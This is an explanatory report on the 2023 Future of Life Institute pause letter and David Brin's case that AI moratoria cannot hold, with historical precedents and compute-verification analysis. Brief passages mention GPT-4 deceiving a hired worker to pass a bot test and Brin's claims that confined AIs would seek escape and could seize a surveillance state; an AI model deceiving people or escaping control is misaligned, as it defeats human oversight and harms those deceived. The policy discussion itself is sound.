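# David Brin's objections to the 2023 AI pause letter and to AI moratoria

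## The 2023 pause letter and the case for it

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking the world's AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. A moratorium is an agreed or imposed halt to a kind of research, for a set time or until certain conditions hold, and a pause is a short moratorium. The American physicist and science fiction author David Brin was among those who rejected the idea. His best-known nonfiction book, *The Transparent Society* (1998), argues that people stay freer when they can watch the powerful than when everyone hides from everyone else. He developed his response to the letter, and to AI moratoria in general, from April 2023 through his book *Ailien Minds* (2026).

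The letter followed several months of rapid AI releases. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January more than 100 million people were using it, according to Murray (2023). ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by adjusting billions of internal numbers to fit a very large collection of writing. Engineers call this process training, and they call the chips and processing time it uses compute. In February Microsoft launched a search engine built on the same technology, and Microsoft's chief executive announced that "a race starts today". *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) recounts that Google declared a "Code Red" and set up a fast-track review to release products sooner. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model. The letter is dated 22 March and reached the newspapers a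 week later.

### What the letter asked for

The central request of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was that all AI laboratories immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and it had to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium.

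The proposed pause was narrow. Most AI research could continue, and the drafters wanted more work on making existing systems accurate, interpretable and safe. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the request concerned a very small pool of developers and did not affect products already on the market. AI power has no obvious unit, so the FAQs used compute to explain what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. They said most researchers treat the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for the resulting system's capability, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. The FAQs did not specify a threshold, and OpenAI had kept the amount of compute used to train GPT-4 secret.

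During the halt, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing compliance, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would meanwhile work with policymakers on a longer list, most of which did not yet exist:

- regulators dedicated to AI, and a system of auditing and certification
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of compute
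- provenance and watermarking methods, which help people tell synthetic material from real and help trace a model that has leaked
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption

Institute staff wrote the text after consulting outside experts, among them Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook. The other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, who could have carried out the request, do not appear among the prominent names. On the day the news broke, as Fortune (2023)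 reported, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented. By 5 May the institute counted 27,565 signatures. (The figure of 50,000 that Struckman and Kupiec give is well above the institute's own.)

### The supporters' reasoning

The case starts from how little anyone understands these systems. Developers can see what goes into a large model and what comes out, but they cannot reliably explain what happens in between. Russell asked Sébastien Bubeck, lead author of an early study of GPT-4 that the letter cites, whether the model had developed internal goals of its own and was acting on them. Bubeck answered, "We have no idea." The institute pointed to cases where this lack of understanding had already mattered in a small way. Researchers had shown in 2022 that a model meant to design medicines could design biochemical weapons instead, and OpenAI's own documentation described how GPT-4, with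 prompting, had tricked a hired worker into solving a test meant to keep out bots. The drafters therefore placed the burden of proof on laboratories, which should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. The required confidence should rise with the size of the possible effects.

Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had acknowledged such risks in public, but none of the companies stopped. Supporters of the letter attribute this to competition. They argue that a company that halts alone falls behind without making the world safer, because its rivals build the system anyway. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that the big developers feared a "winner-take-all competition" and that a pause was improbable partly because they did not trust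 one another to join it. Bengio told the Financial Times in May that the race was becoming "a vicious circle" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the institute, blamed "Moloch", a monster in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* whose name Tegmark and others use for destructive pressures that nobody chose.

If no developer can stop alone, the remedy is a joint pause. OpenAI had written that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute. The drafters quoted this passage and replied, "That point is now."

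How well a joint halt works depends on what the laboratories want. The institute believed that they would like to pause and kept going only because of competitive pressure. If so, the problem is trust, and a public promise that everyone can check may be enough, because a laboratory that sees the others have stopped has no reason to start again. But if one laboratory would rather keep training while the others wait, a promise will not stop it, and somebody has to enforce the halt. The letter covers both cases, with verification for the first and a government moratorium for the second, but it gives almost no detail on how either would work.

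Critics immediately asked whether other countries would use the time to catch up. The institute replied that six months is too short for that, and that nobody "wins" by building something uncontrollable. But it also said that the governance measures on its list would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". These answers are in tension, because a shorter pause gives a rival less to gain by ignoring it but also leaves everyone less time to finish anything. The institute seems to have had fairly modest hopes for the six months themselves: that companies would begin to coordinate, and that the political will to do the rest would last.

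It also offered precedents. In the 1970s biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California drew up rules for doing the work safely. A footnote to the letter adds human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous to study them.

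### What early signatories expected

Struckman and Kupiec, then students at MIT, wanted to know whether the signatories believed all this. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. Their 143 emails brought 37 contributions, and they spoke with 21 people. They admit that the sample is small and self-selected. It also includes hardly anyone who had declined to sign. It is still good evidence of why early signatories signed, because the respondents read and approved the way the paper presents them.

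Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, said, "I don't believe anybody that signed that letter would actually expect" a pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Most did not fear human extinction. They worried about mass-produced, convincing falsehoods, lost jobs, people growing attached to chatbots, fraud, weapons, and a few companies gathering too much power. James Koppel, a software researcher, was an exception. He held that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build anything stronger than GPT-4.

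Some signatories wanted to give developers an excuse to be cautious. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious" and believed that they had slowed a little, though he granted that nobody could know. Others wanted to influence governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Many wanted the public to pay attention, and Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave predictably in new situations, said he would be content with that even if the moratorium failed. They all thought that development was going too fast and that the market alone should not set the pace.

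A critic's argument that no pause would hold counts against the letter's request as written and against anyone who signed hoping to get it. It has much less force against people who already thought a pause unlikely and signed to raise an alarm.

### Yudkowsky's refusal to sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, refused to sign the letter. He wrote in TIME on 29 March that it understated the danger and asked for too little, though he respected those who had signed and thought a six-month moratorium would be better than none.

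The letter focused on AI that competes with humans, but Yudkowsky considers the decisive point to be when AI becomes smarter than humans, which a laboratory might pass without noticing. He expects that building such AI under anything like present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. Researchers normally learn from failed attempts, but he thinks nobody would survive the first failure to learn from it. Getting from the first idea of AI to GPT-4 took more than sixty years, and he thinks that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long, which is at least thirty years, compared with the letter's proposed pause of six months.

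He therefore asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and cap the compute used in training, lowering the cap as methods grew more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built such a cluster, the members should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. In notes added over the next two days, he denied having proposed nuclear strikes and conceded that treaties normally bind only those who sign them, which made his proposal extraordinary. He did not expect anyone to adopt it, but he made explicit what the institute had left vague, that a moratorium binding countries that have not agreed to it ultimately depends on force.

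### What followed

No major laboratory announced a halt. Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. In September, with the six months nearly up, Tegmark told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause." His main goal had been to let people voice their worry without being branded scaremongers, and he thought the letter was an overwhelming success in that respect. He cited hearings in the US Senate and a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause.

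The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) also lists a tougher draft AI law in the European Union and emergency meetings at the White House among the letter's effects. All of these came after the letter, but they also came after ChatGPT and GPT-4, so it is hard to tell how much of the alarm the letter caused and how much it merely expressed. Some signatories were less pleased than Tegmark. In the same document, the psychologist Gary Marcus complained that there had been much talk and many photo opportunities but no new laws.

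On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a different kind of request in its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would be lifted only if scientists broadly agree that developers can do the work safely and keep control of the result, and the public firmly supports the work. Bloomberg reported the launch in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories ranged from Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, to Steve Bannon and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and their number later passed 71,000.

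The later statement dropped the six-month limit and the GPT-4 threshold. Russell denied that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures before a dangerous product goes ahead. This report counts a halt that lasts until conditions are met as a moratorium, though his description does capture where the burden of proof would fall. The policy analyst Dean Ball and others objected that the statement gave no details of how to carry it out, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. The writer Scott Alexander and others replied that agreement on the aim comes first and gives people a reason to work out the details.

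Polling gave the second condition some support. In a national survey that the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% favoured the unregulated status quo. Hardin's announcement for the institute, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Tegmark: "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, since people who do not endorse the status quo may want different things or have no opinion.

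*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, repeats the central premise of the 2023 letter's supporters that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Its signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They did not ask for a pause, but for the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that would make one possible, which they said the world lacks today. In September Amodei went further and called on AI companies to coordinate a slowdown, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly supported him, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026).

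Later that month, world leaders at the United Nations made similar appeals. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed them on behalf of the institute but said the urgency called for practical solutions. Other groups wanted more than pacing. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records a demand to halt frontier AI worldwide. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press-freedom group, announced on 9 October in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) that it had joined other members of an international free-expression network in making such a call.

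## Brin's case that a moratorium would not hold

Brin replied to the pause letter about three weeks after its date, in a blog post of 13 April titled *Danger, the skAI is falling!* (Brin, 2023). The post mostly answers a talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit known for criticizing social media. Brin treats the talk and the letter as one campaign, so some of his sharpest remarks answer claims the letter does not contain. He made the same case that month on a podcast from the engineering company Jacobs, and again in his 2026 book.

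Brin thinks the letter makes strong points about how language models could worsen existing social problems, and he agrees with Harris and Raskin that nobody knows how to keep such systems in line with human values for long. He is less worried about extinction. Harris and Raskin had said that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of it, and Brin called the figure bogus, the sort of result a loaded question produces. (The figure comes from a 2022 survey in which only 162 people answered the relevant question, which is a better reason to distrust it than the one he gave.) He therefore disagrees with the letter mainly about whether a pause could work, though he concedes that one scientific moratorium did.

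### The argument from Asilomar

That moratorium was the pause on recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s. Put together from the post, the podcast and the book, Brin's argument runs:

1. The recombinant DNA pause held because the laboratories were few, known and mature, their governments agreed to it, and practical safety measures were already on the table.
2. None of this is true of AI, or likely to become true soon.
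3. So a pause on AI will fail.

The history supports much of the first premise. In July 1974 eleven American biologists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Berg's group also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for an advisory committee and called for an international meeting. About 150 people attended that meeting at Asilomar in February 1975. They agreed to let most of the work go ahead, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, and in June 1976 the NIH issued detailed guidelines for the researchers it funded.

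The field was small, as Brin says, and public grants funded most of it, which gave governments a simple way to enforce the rules. It also had almost no commercial stake in continuing the research. Genentech, the first company built on the technique, was founded in April 1976, more than a year after the conference.

Brin's claim that the safety measures were ready before the pause began is weaker. Laboratories already had sealed cabinets and airlocks for handling dangerous germs, but much of the Asilomar agreement rested on a newer idea, using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants worked out the role of these bacteria at the conference, and Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama took about another year to produce a suitable strain. Some of the practical measures thus came out of the pause, which is what the 2023 letter was meant to achieve for AI. The AI effort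 had less to start from, however, because biologists already knew what containing a microbe meant, while the letter could not point to any comparable method for a large model.

Brin also told Jacobs that the biologists "shut down their labs for six months". In fact, they deferred particular experiments and continued nearly all their other work. Thorsteinson, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, says the voluntary pause lasted seven months and doubts that one would work for AI. The 1974 request must have been easier to honour because it was narrow. The 2023 request was also narrow, but it would have stopped the main business of the companies concerned.

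*AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, Metro Silicon Valley's excerpt from Brin's book, adds a less successful attempt to repeat what the biologists had done. In January 2017 AI researchers met at Asilomar at a meeting organised by the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter six years later. The meeting produced 23 principles (Brin says 22), one of which asked developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind endorsed them, and by early 2023 their companies were racing each other. This suggests that good intentions among people who know one another are not enough once a great deal of money is involved, though it was not a failed moratorium, because the principles never asked anyone to stop.

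### The Soviet programme

Brin's account of Asilomar leaves out a Soviet weapons programme that bears on his point about hidden work. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but provides for no inspections. Over the next two years its leaders began building Biopreparat, a network of institutes that developed biological weapons under civilian cover. Soviet scientists attended the 1975 Asilomar conference. In the years that followed, Biopreparat's staff worked on antibiotic-resistant strains of plague and anthrax, close to the kind of experiment that Berg's group had asked everyone to put off. Western governments grasped the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected in 1989.

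Brin could fairly cite this as proof that a secretive state will ignore a moratorium. But it also means that not all the important players of the 1970s were known, so by his own test the pause should have failed. He and most historians count it as a success because it was meant to prevent accidents in ordinary laboratories and gave them workable rules for doing so, which a weapons programme elsewhere did not undo. Whether an AI pause could also succeed without binding everyone depends on which danger it is meant to address.

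Brin's argument also requires that each of these conditions was necessary, so that a pause on AI would fail without them. A single success can show only that the conditions were enough. To show that they were necessary, he would have to look at other moratoria, but he says there are none, since a pause of this kind worked, in his word, "once".

### Whether it worked only once

In another case, after two teams had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread between ferrets, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to such work in January 2012. It lasted until January 2013, when they ended it for countries that had settled their safety rules. Researchers in countries still waiting for rules, including the United States, were to hold off longer.

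The US government went further in October 2014, when it stopped funding gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The order initially halted about twenty projects, roughly half of which officials later allowed to resume. In December 2017, the government replaced it with case-by-case review of proposals. The pause held as a condition on federal funding, but it did not bind other countries, and the government could only ask privately funded researchers to join. It was also hard to decide which experiments the order covered. The NIH concluded that it did not cover certain US-funded bat coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and critics still dispute that decision. An AI pause based on a compute threshold would lead to similar arguments about what it covered.

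Human gene editing is the hardest case to judge. In 2015 scientists said nobody should edit embryos in ways that children would inherit and pass on, at least until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to it. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, called for a formal moratorium. Governments never jointly adopted one, but more than seventy countries prohibit the practice. By the end of 2025 no other scientist had publicly followed He. These restraints did not stop He Jiankui, but they seem to have kept the practice extremely rare.

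At least two more pauses held among the people they covered, and an informal ban survived a flagrant breach, so Brin's "once" is too strong. But these cases do support his conditions for a pause to hold. They all involved small communities of specialists who depended on public funds or medical licences, and nobody expected to make a fortune by defecting. I doubt that is a coincidence. Training the largest AI models resembles these cases only in that few organisations can do it, and even that resemblance has weakened over time. By the middle of 2025, around thirty models had reached the scale of GPT-4.

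### The nuclear comparison

Harris and Raskin credited humanity's survival since 1945 partly to the United Nations and international controls on nuclear weapons. Brin calls this wholly wrong. He says that the warnings of Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, and the petitions of the physicist Leo Szilard changed nothing. He argues that a balance of power between armed rivals kept the peace, an idea he credits to Edward Teller, a principal designer of the hydrogen bomb. He writes that the controls "don't even enter into it". He allows that films and novels about nuclear war helped by frightening the public into demanding care.

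Brin is right about Szilard's best-known petition. Seventy scientists on the bomb project signed it in July 1945, and it never reached President Truman. Deterrence is also a serious explanation of why the superpowers did not fight. But Teller is an odd person to credit with the theory, since strategists such as Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling did far more to develop it.

The claim about controls is much harder to defend, and the history of nuclear testing provides evidence for both sides. In November 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing without a treaty or inspectors, and the halt lasted nearly three years. France, which was not part of it, exploded its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and set off the largest bomb in history the following month. The moratorium, which rivals had agreed to without verification, collapsed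 much as Brin would predict.

Two years later the same three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions with its own instruments. All three kept to the treaty, and it greatly reduced radioactive fallout even though France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Public pressure, including a petition from the chemist Linus Pauling that about 11,000 scientists signed, helped bring about the treaty, which Teller urged the Senate to reject.

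The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, goes further. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb within about a decade, and today nine do. The treaty is only part of the reason, since many countries went without weapons because an American guarantee protected them, which is another case of balance of power. North Korea left the treaty and built a bomb, and Iraq hid a weapons programme from the inspectors until its defeat in 1991. But inspections made it harder to cheat undetected, and after Iraq the agency gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites.

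Near the end of his post, Brin concedes that controls did exist, in "treaties by and between sovereign nations". This undercuts most of his argument, because an international AI moratorium would be such a treaty. His remaining argument is that treaties last when they suit the parties and each party can monitor the others, which supporters of a verified pause could accept.

Deterrence is poorly suited to their main fear. A threat of retaliation can stop a government from using a weapon it controls, but it does nothing to prevent an accident with a system that its builders cannot control. It also did not stop either side in the Cold War from building tens of thousands of warheads. Brin proposes setting up the balance among the AIs themselves, by rewarding them for exposing one another.

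### Whether a pause must bind everyone

In the 2026 Metro Silicon Valley excerpt, Brin writes that "you will never get all parties to agree". He means companies that expect trillions in profits, secret laboratories and Wall Street trading firms. The Internet Governance Project (IGP), a policy research group at Georgia Tech, takes a similar view. IGP's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) repeats the group's earlier conclusion that an effective moratorium would need every government and computer industry firm to comply, and that some of them do not want to.

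The value of a partial pause depends on how far behind the holdouts are. Suppose the leading laboratories stop for six months and the best developer outside the agreement is a year behind them. When the pause ends, that developer still has not caught up, nobody has trained a more powerful system than before, and the world has had six months to prepare. If the outsider is only three months behind, it takes the lead halfway through the pause, and the most advanced work moves to a place where others may be unable to see it. A partial pause is therefore useful for roughly the length of the participants' lead. Brin would add that the lead shrinks faster than this suggests, because frustrated researchers would leave for the holdouts. But it might shrink more slowly if the holdouts depend on copying the leaders.

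Yudkowsky expects the first superhuman system to kill everyone no matter who builds it, so his position requires a long ban that binds everybody. Brin (2025) addressed such a ban in *AI and consciousness* in May 2025, before Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Brin argued that if AI can be built at all, only an absolute dictatorship with total surveillance of the planet could stop someone from building it in a secret laboratory or a basement. Such surveillance would itself require AI, and the state created to prevent AI would then be a ready-made tool for an AI to seize.

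This new step in his argument is a good one against a permanent ban on something anyone can make at home, but it depends heavily on the assumption that dangerous AI can be built in a basement. Inspectors can limit the spread of nuclear weapons without watching every household because enriching uranium takes large and unusual plants. As long as the most powerful AI systems need huge data centres, governments could watch those instead. Better methods may eventually put dangerous training within reach of much smaller groups, which would make the dilemma far more serious, but this has little bearing on a six-month pause.

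Some campaigners have tried to solve the problem of who stops first. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) describes a July 2026 march in San Francisco with a single demand, that the head of every major laboratory publicly commit to pausing if every other major laboratory credibly does the same. A company gives up little by making this promise and need not fear halting alone, since it doesn't have to stop until its rivals do. But the plan doesn't cover small or hidden developers, and any major laboratory can block the pause by refusing, because its refusal releases all the others.

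### From 2023 to 2026

Brin's view of moratoria has hardly changed, but he has added reasons for it, and his objection to the 2023 letter has grown into a case against nearly every form of control from above. In March 2024 he complained that AI would change too fast for even the most agile regulators. That August, in *Contemplating life*, Brin (2024) argued that central control was doomed too, because a ruling party that controls a powerful AI would end up under the AI's control. In his May 2026 updates to *Ailien Minds* (2026), he argued against confinement as well, saying that isolating AIs creates incentives to escape and that the ones that escape will be the ancestors of all that follow. In August 2026, in *AI-volution in our sudden, CAImbrian Explosion*, Brin (2026) described competition among AIs under clear incentives as "the only conceivable route to anything like a soft landing".

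Brin gets some details wrong. The book excerpt dates the petition to early 2025, possibly because he confused it with that October's statement on superintelligence, which the Center for AI Safety also described as a call for a moratorium. He names Yudkowsky among the petition's participants, though Yudkowsky refused to sign, and on the podcast he puts Asilomar in the 1990s. These errors do not affect his reasoning. It matters more that he often speaks of a halt to "AI research", when the letter covered only the largest training runs. In 2023 he estimated that about fifty major organisations were building such systems. Very few of them could then have trained anything beyond GPT-4, so the agreement he called impossible needed far fewer parties than he implied.

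Part of Brin's second premise is also out of date. When he wrote in 2023, no head of a leading laboratory had backed a pause. The employees' statement of July 2026 (covered in Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and Amodei's call for a slowdown that September both came from inside companies that stand to make the enormous profits Brin had in mind. Amodei runs one of those companies, so he is among the people Brin expected never to agree.

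Amodei's proposals were mild, however. They included letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies and cooperating with government on safety standards. McKay (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of*, judged that none of the plan's three steps would slow AI development much on its own. The biologists of 1974 had stopped their experiments before they had an agreement, whereas the AI companies' leaders in 2026 were asking for an agreement first. Neither Amodei's essay nor the employees' statement committed any government to one.

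## Whether a pause could be checked, and who would gain from it

Brin thinks a moratorium would fail and also do harm. He argues that if careful developers stop, the least accountable ones will take the lead. State laboratories hidden in the Himalaya or the Gobi would carry on, and researchers who resented the halt would join them. Wall Street trading firms, which he calls the most dangerous home of secret AI research, would ignore it. The 2026 book excerpt in Metro Silicon Valley repeats this argument almost unchanged, adding Siberia to the list of places.

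Brin offers no evidence that such a state laboratory exists, and the places he suggests would be poor ones to hide it. A large, isolated data centre in a desert, with its own power lines and cooling towers, is about the easiest kind to spot from orbit. A government could hide the laboratory better in an industrial suburb, or inside a data centre declared for another purpose.

This worry is common among people with power over the outcome. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes US Vice President JD Vance, who said he did not know whether to pause dangerous AI development, because China might not pause too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

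### The Qian case

Brin's example of talent flight is the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen. Qian came to the United States from China in 1935 and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the FBI accused him of having joined the Communist Party in the 1930s, and the army revoked his security clearance. When he tried to leave, officials stopped him because of what he knew, and they kept him under something close to house arrest for five years. He went home in 1955, during negotiations in which China released captured American airmen, and then led China's missile programme. (Brin credits him with advancing the nuclear programme too, but another Qian, the Paris-trained physicist Qian Sanqiang, did more for the bomb.)

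Brin is right that official suspicion gave a rival an extremely valuable engineer, but Qian's case is a poor guide to what a pause would do. He left for China, where he was born, because the American government treated him as an enemy. Nobody had halted American rocket research in 1950. A pause that allowed most AI research to continue, as the 2023 letter proposed, would give researchers much less reason to leave. Loyalty investigations of Chinese-born researchers would be a closer parallel, and a race with China makes those more likely.

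### Trading firms and DeepSeek

Brin says about a dozen trading houses hire the brightest young mathematicians to build five "laws" into their high-frequency trading programs, which trade within fractions of a second. Under these laws, the programs must be feral, predatory, amoral, secretive and insatiable. The term "laws" alludes to Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. Brin, who wrote a novel in Asimov's series, fears such programs could turn on humanity "any day".

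He cites no document or insider for the five laws. They better describe trading in general, since a program that competes with other traders does exploit their mistakes, hide its methods and keep seeking more profit. The firms have the means to do serious AI research. XTX Markets of London owns more than 20,000 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, and in 2024 it announced a data-centre project in Finland costing over a billion euros. But the firms' known work is mostly price forecasting, and high-frequency trades happen far too quickly for a large language model to respond. Trading software can still do damage quickly. In 2012 a simple program with a mistake in it lost Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

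DeepSeek is the best evidence for Brin's argument. High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou, China, had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export. On 14 April 2023, the day after Brin's post, it announced a laboratory to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. The laboratory became DeepSeek, which by January 2025 had released a model that rivalled the best American ones. Anyone deciding in March 2023 who should join a pause would probably have left out High-Flyer.

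Other details of the DeepSeek case weaken Brin's argument. High-Flyer announced the project publicly and kept it separate from its trading business, and DeepSeek published its models along with detailed accounts of how it built them. American trading firms would also be among the easier holdouts to control, because regulators already license them and inspect their records. Brin asks whether anyone thinks "some petition" will control them. A petition wouldn't, but the letter also asked for a government moratorium, which could control them by law.

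### When cheating pays

*Against an AI Research Moratorium*, a 2023 forum post, makes a similar argument using game theory. Each group that seeks power can cooperate with a moratorium, defect openly, or "stealth-defect" (promise to stop but continue in secret). Those who cooperate lose power relative to those who cheat. The author therefore predicts a covert arms race that the most secretive and paranoid groups are most likely to win, and says this holds whatever the probability of catastrophe.

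That last claim is wrong. Suppose a cheat gains G if its system stays under control and loses L if it doesn't, and the chance of losing control is p. If nobody else is cheating, cheating is worthwhile on average only when (1 − p)G is greater than pL. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 100, cheating is worthwhile at a 5% chance of losing control, because 9.5 is more than 5, but not at 10%, because 9 is less than 10. The cheat will act on its own estimate of the danger, which may be too low.

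One commenter compared AI developers to people paid to push a bus full of children towards a cliff, who should simply stop. Another replied that fog hides the cliff, most of the pushers doubt it is there, and one pusher is enough to keep the bus moving. This reply defends much of the original argument, because a developer who expects the others to continue saves nobody by stopping, even if it believes in the danger.

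Suppose inspectors have a chance q of catching the cheat before it finishes, and the penalty is F. Cheating is then worthwhile only if (1 − q)[(1 − p)G − pL] is greater than qF. In the 5% case above, a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of 5 are enough to deter cheating, since 2.25 is less than 2.5. The numbers are invented, but they show that inspection need not be perfect to work.

Commenters pointed out that a secret laboratory would struggle to hire, because it needs capable people who will not talk and can't find out whether a candidate will talk without first revealing too much. One of them raised Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests for years, as a possible counterexample. The post's remedy is to make all code and training data public and treat concealment as a crime, but someone would still have to detect the concealment.

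### Marcus and the value of a lead

How much a developer gains by ignoring a pause also depends on what the next model can do. According to Brin, Gary Marcus argued that GPT-5 would not be a general intelligence, so China or another secretive developer could gain little from a pause in the West. That spring, in *GPT-5 and irrational exuberance*, Marcus wrote that if China won, it would be partly through data, better allocation of resources and better education, and by inventing something new, rather than by scaling up the "rickety contraption" that obsessed the West.

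Brin agreed that such models have no awareness but called the conclusion a non sequitur. A system that can persuade or fool millions of people gives power to whoever monopolises it, whether or not it is sapient.

Brin has the stronger argument here. The clearest evidence since then comes from hacking rather than persuasion. A comment published with *Pacing the Frontier* reports that leading AI agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software. A government with a six-month lead in that ability has an advantage, whatever the system is called. That advantage makes it more tempting to cheat on a pause and more valuable to check for cheating.

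### Finding hidden data centres

The letter asked for a pause that others could verify, and its supporters' main answer to Brin is that large training runs are hard to hide. These runs need thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity, and buildings that can remove the heat. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. Because there are so few suppliers, an agreement could track new chips from the factory, or halt production if tracking failed.

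Finding chips that already exist is harder. A site with about 10,000 H100 chips, Nvidia's leading model in 2023, draws roughly 10 megawatts and has cooling towers that look unusual for a building of its size, so satellites can usually find it. One image classifier detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and none below. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same sort of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

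Whether this is good enough depends on where an agreement sets its limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with strict caps on the computation in a training run, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If an H100 sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly 40% of its peak, it performs about 6.3 × 10²¹ operations in six months. Dividing each cap by that figure gives the number of H100s a site would need to reach the cap within a six-month pause.

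| Training run (operations) | H100 chips needed to finish in six months | Chance of finding the site from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 160 | almost none |
| 10²⁵ | 1,600 | poor |
| 2 × 10²⁵ (a common estimate for GPT-4) | 3,200 | poor |
| 10²⁶ | 16,000 | good, unless the owner hides it |
| 10²⁷ | 160,000 | good, and hard to hide |

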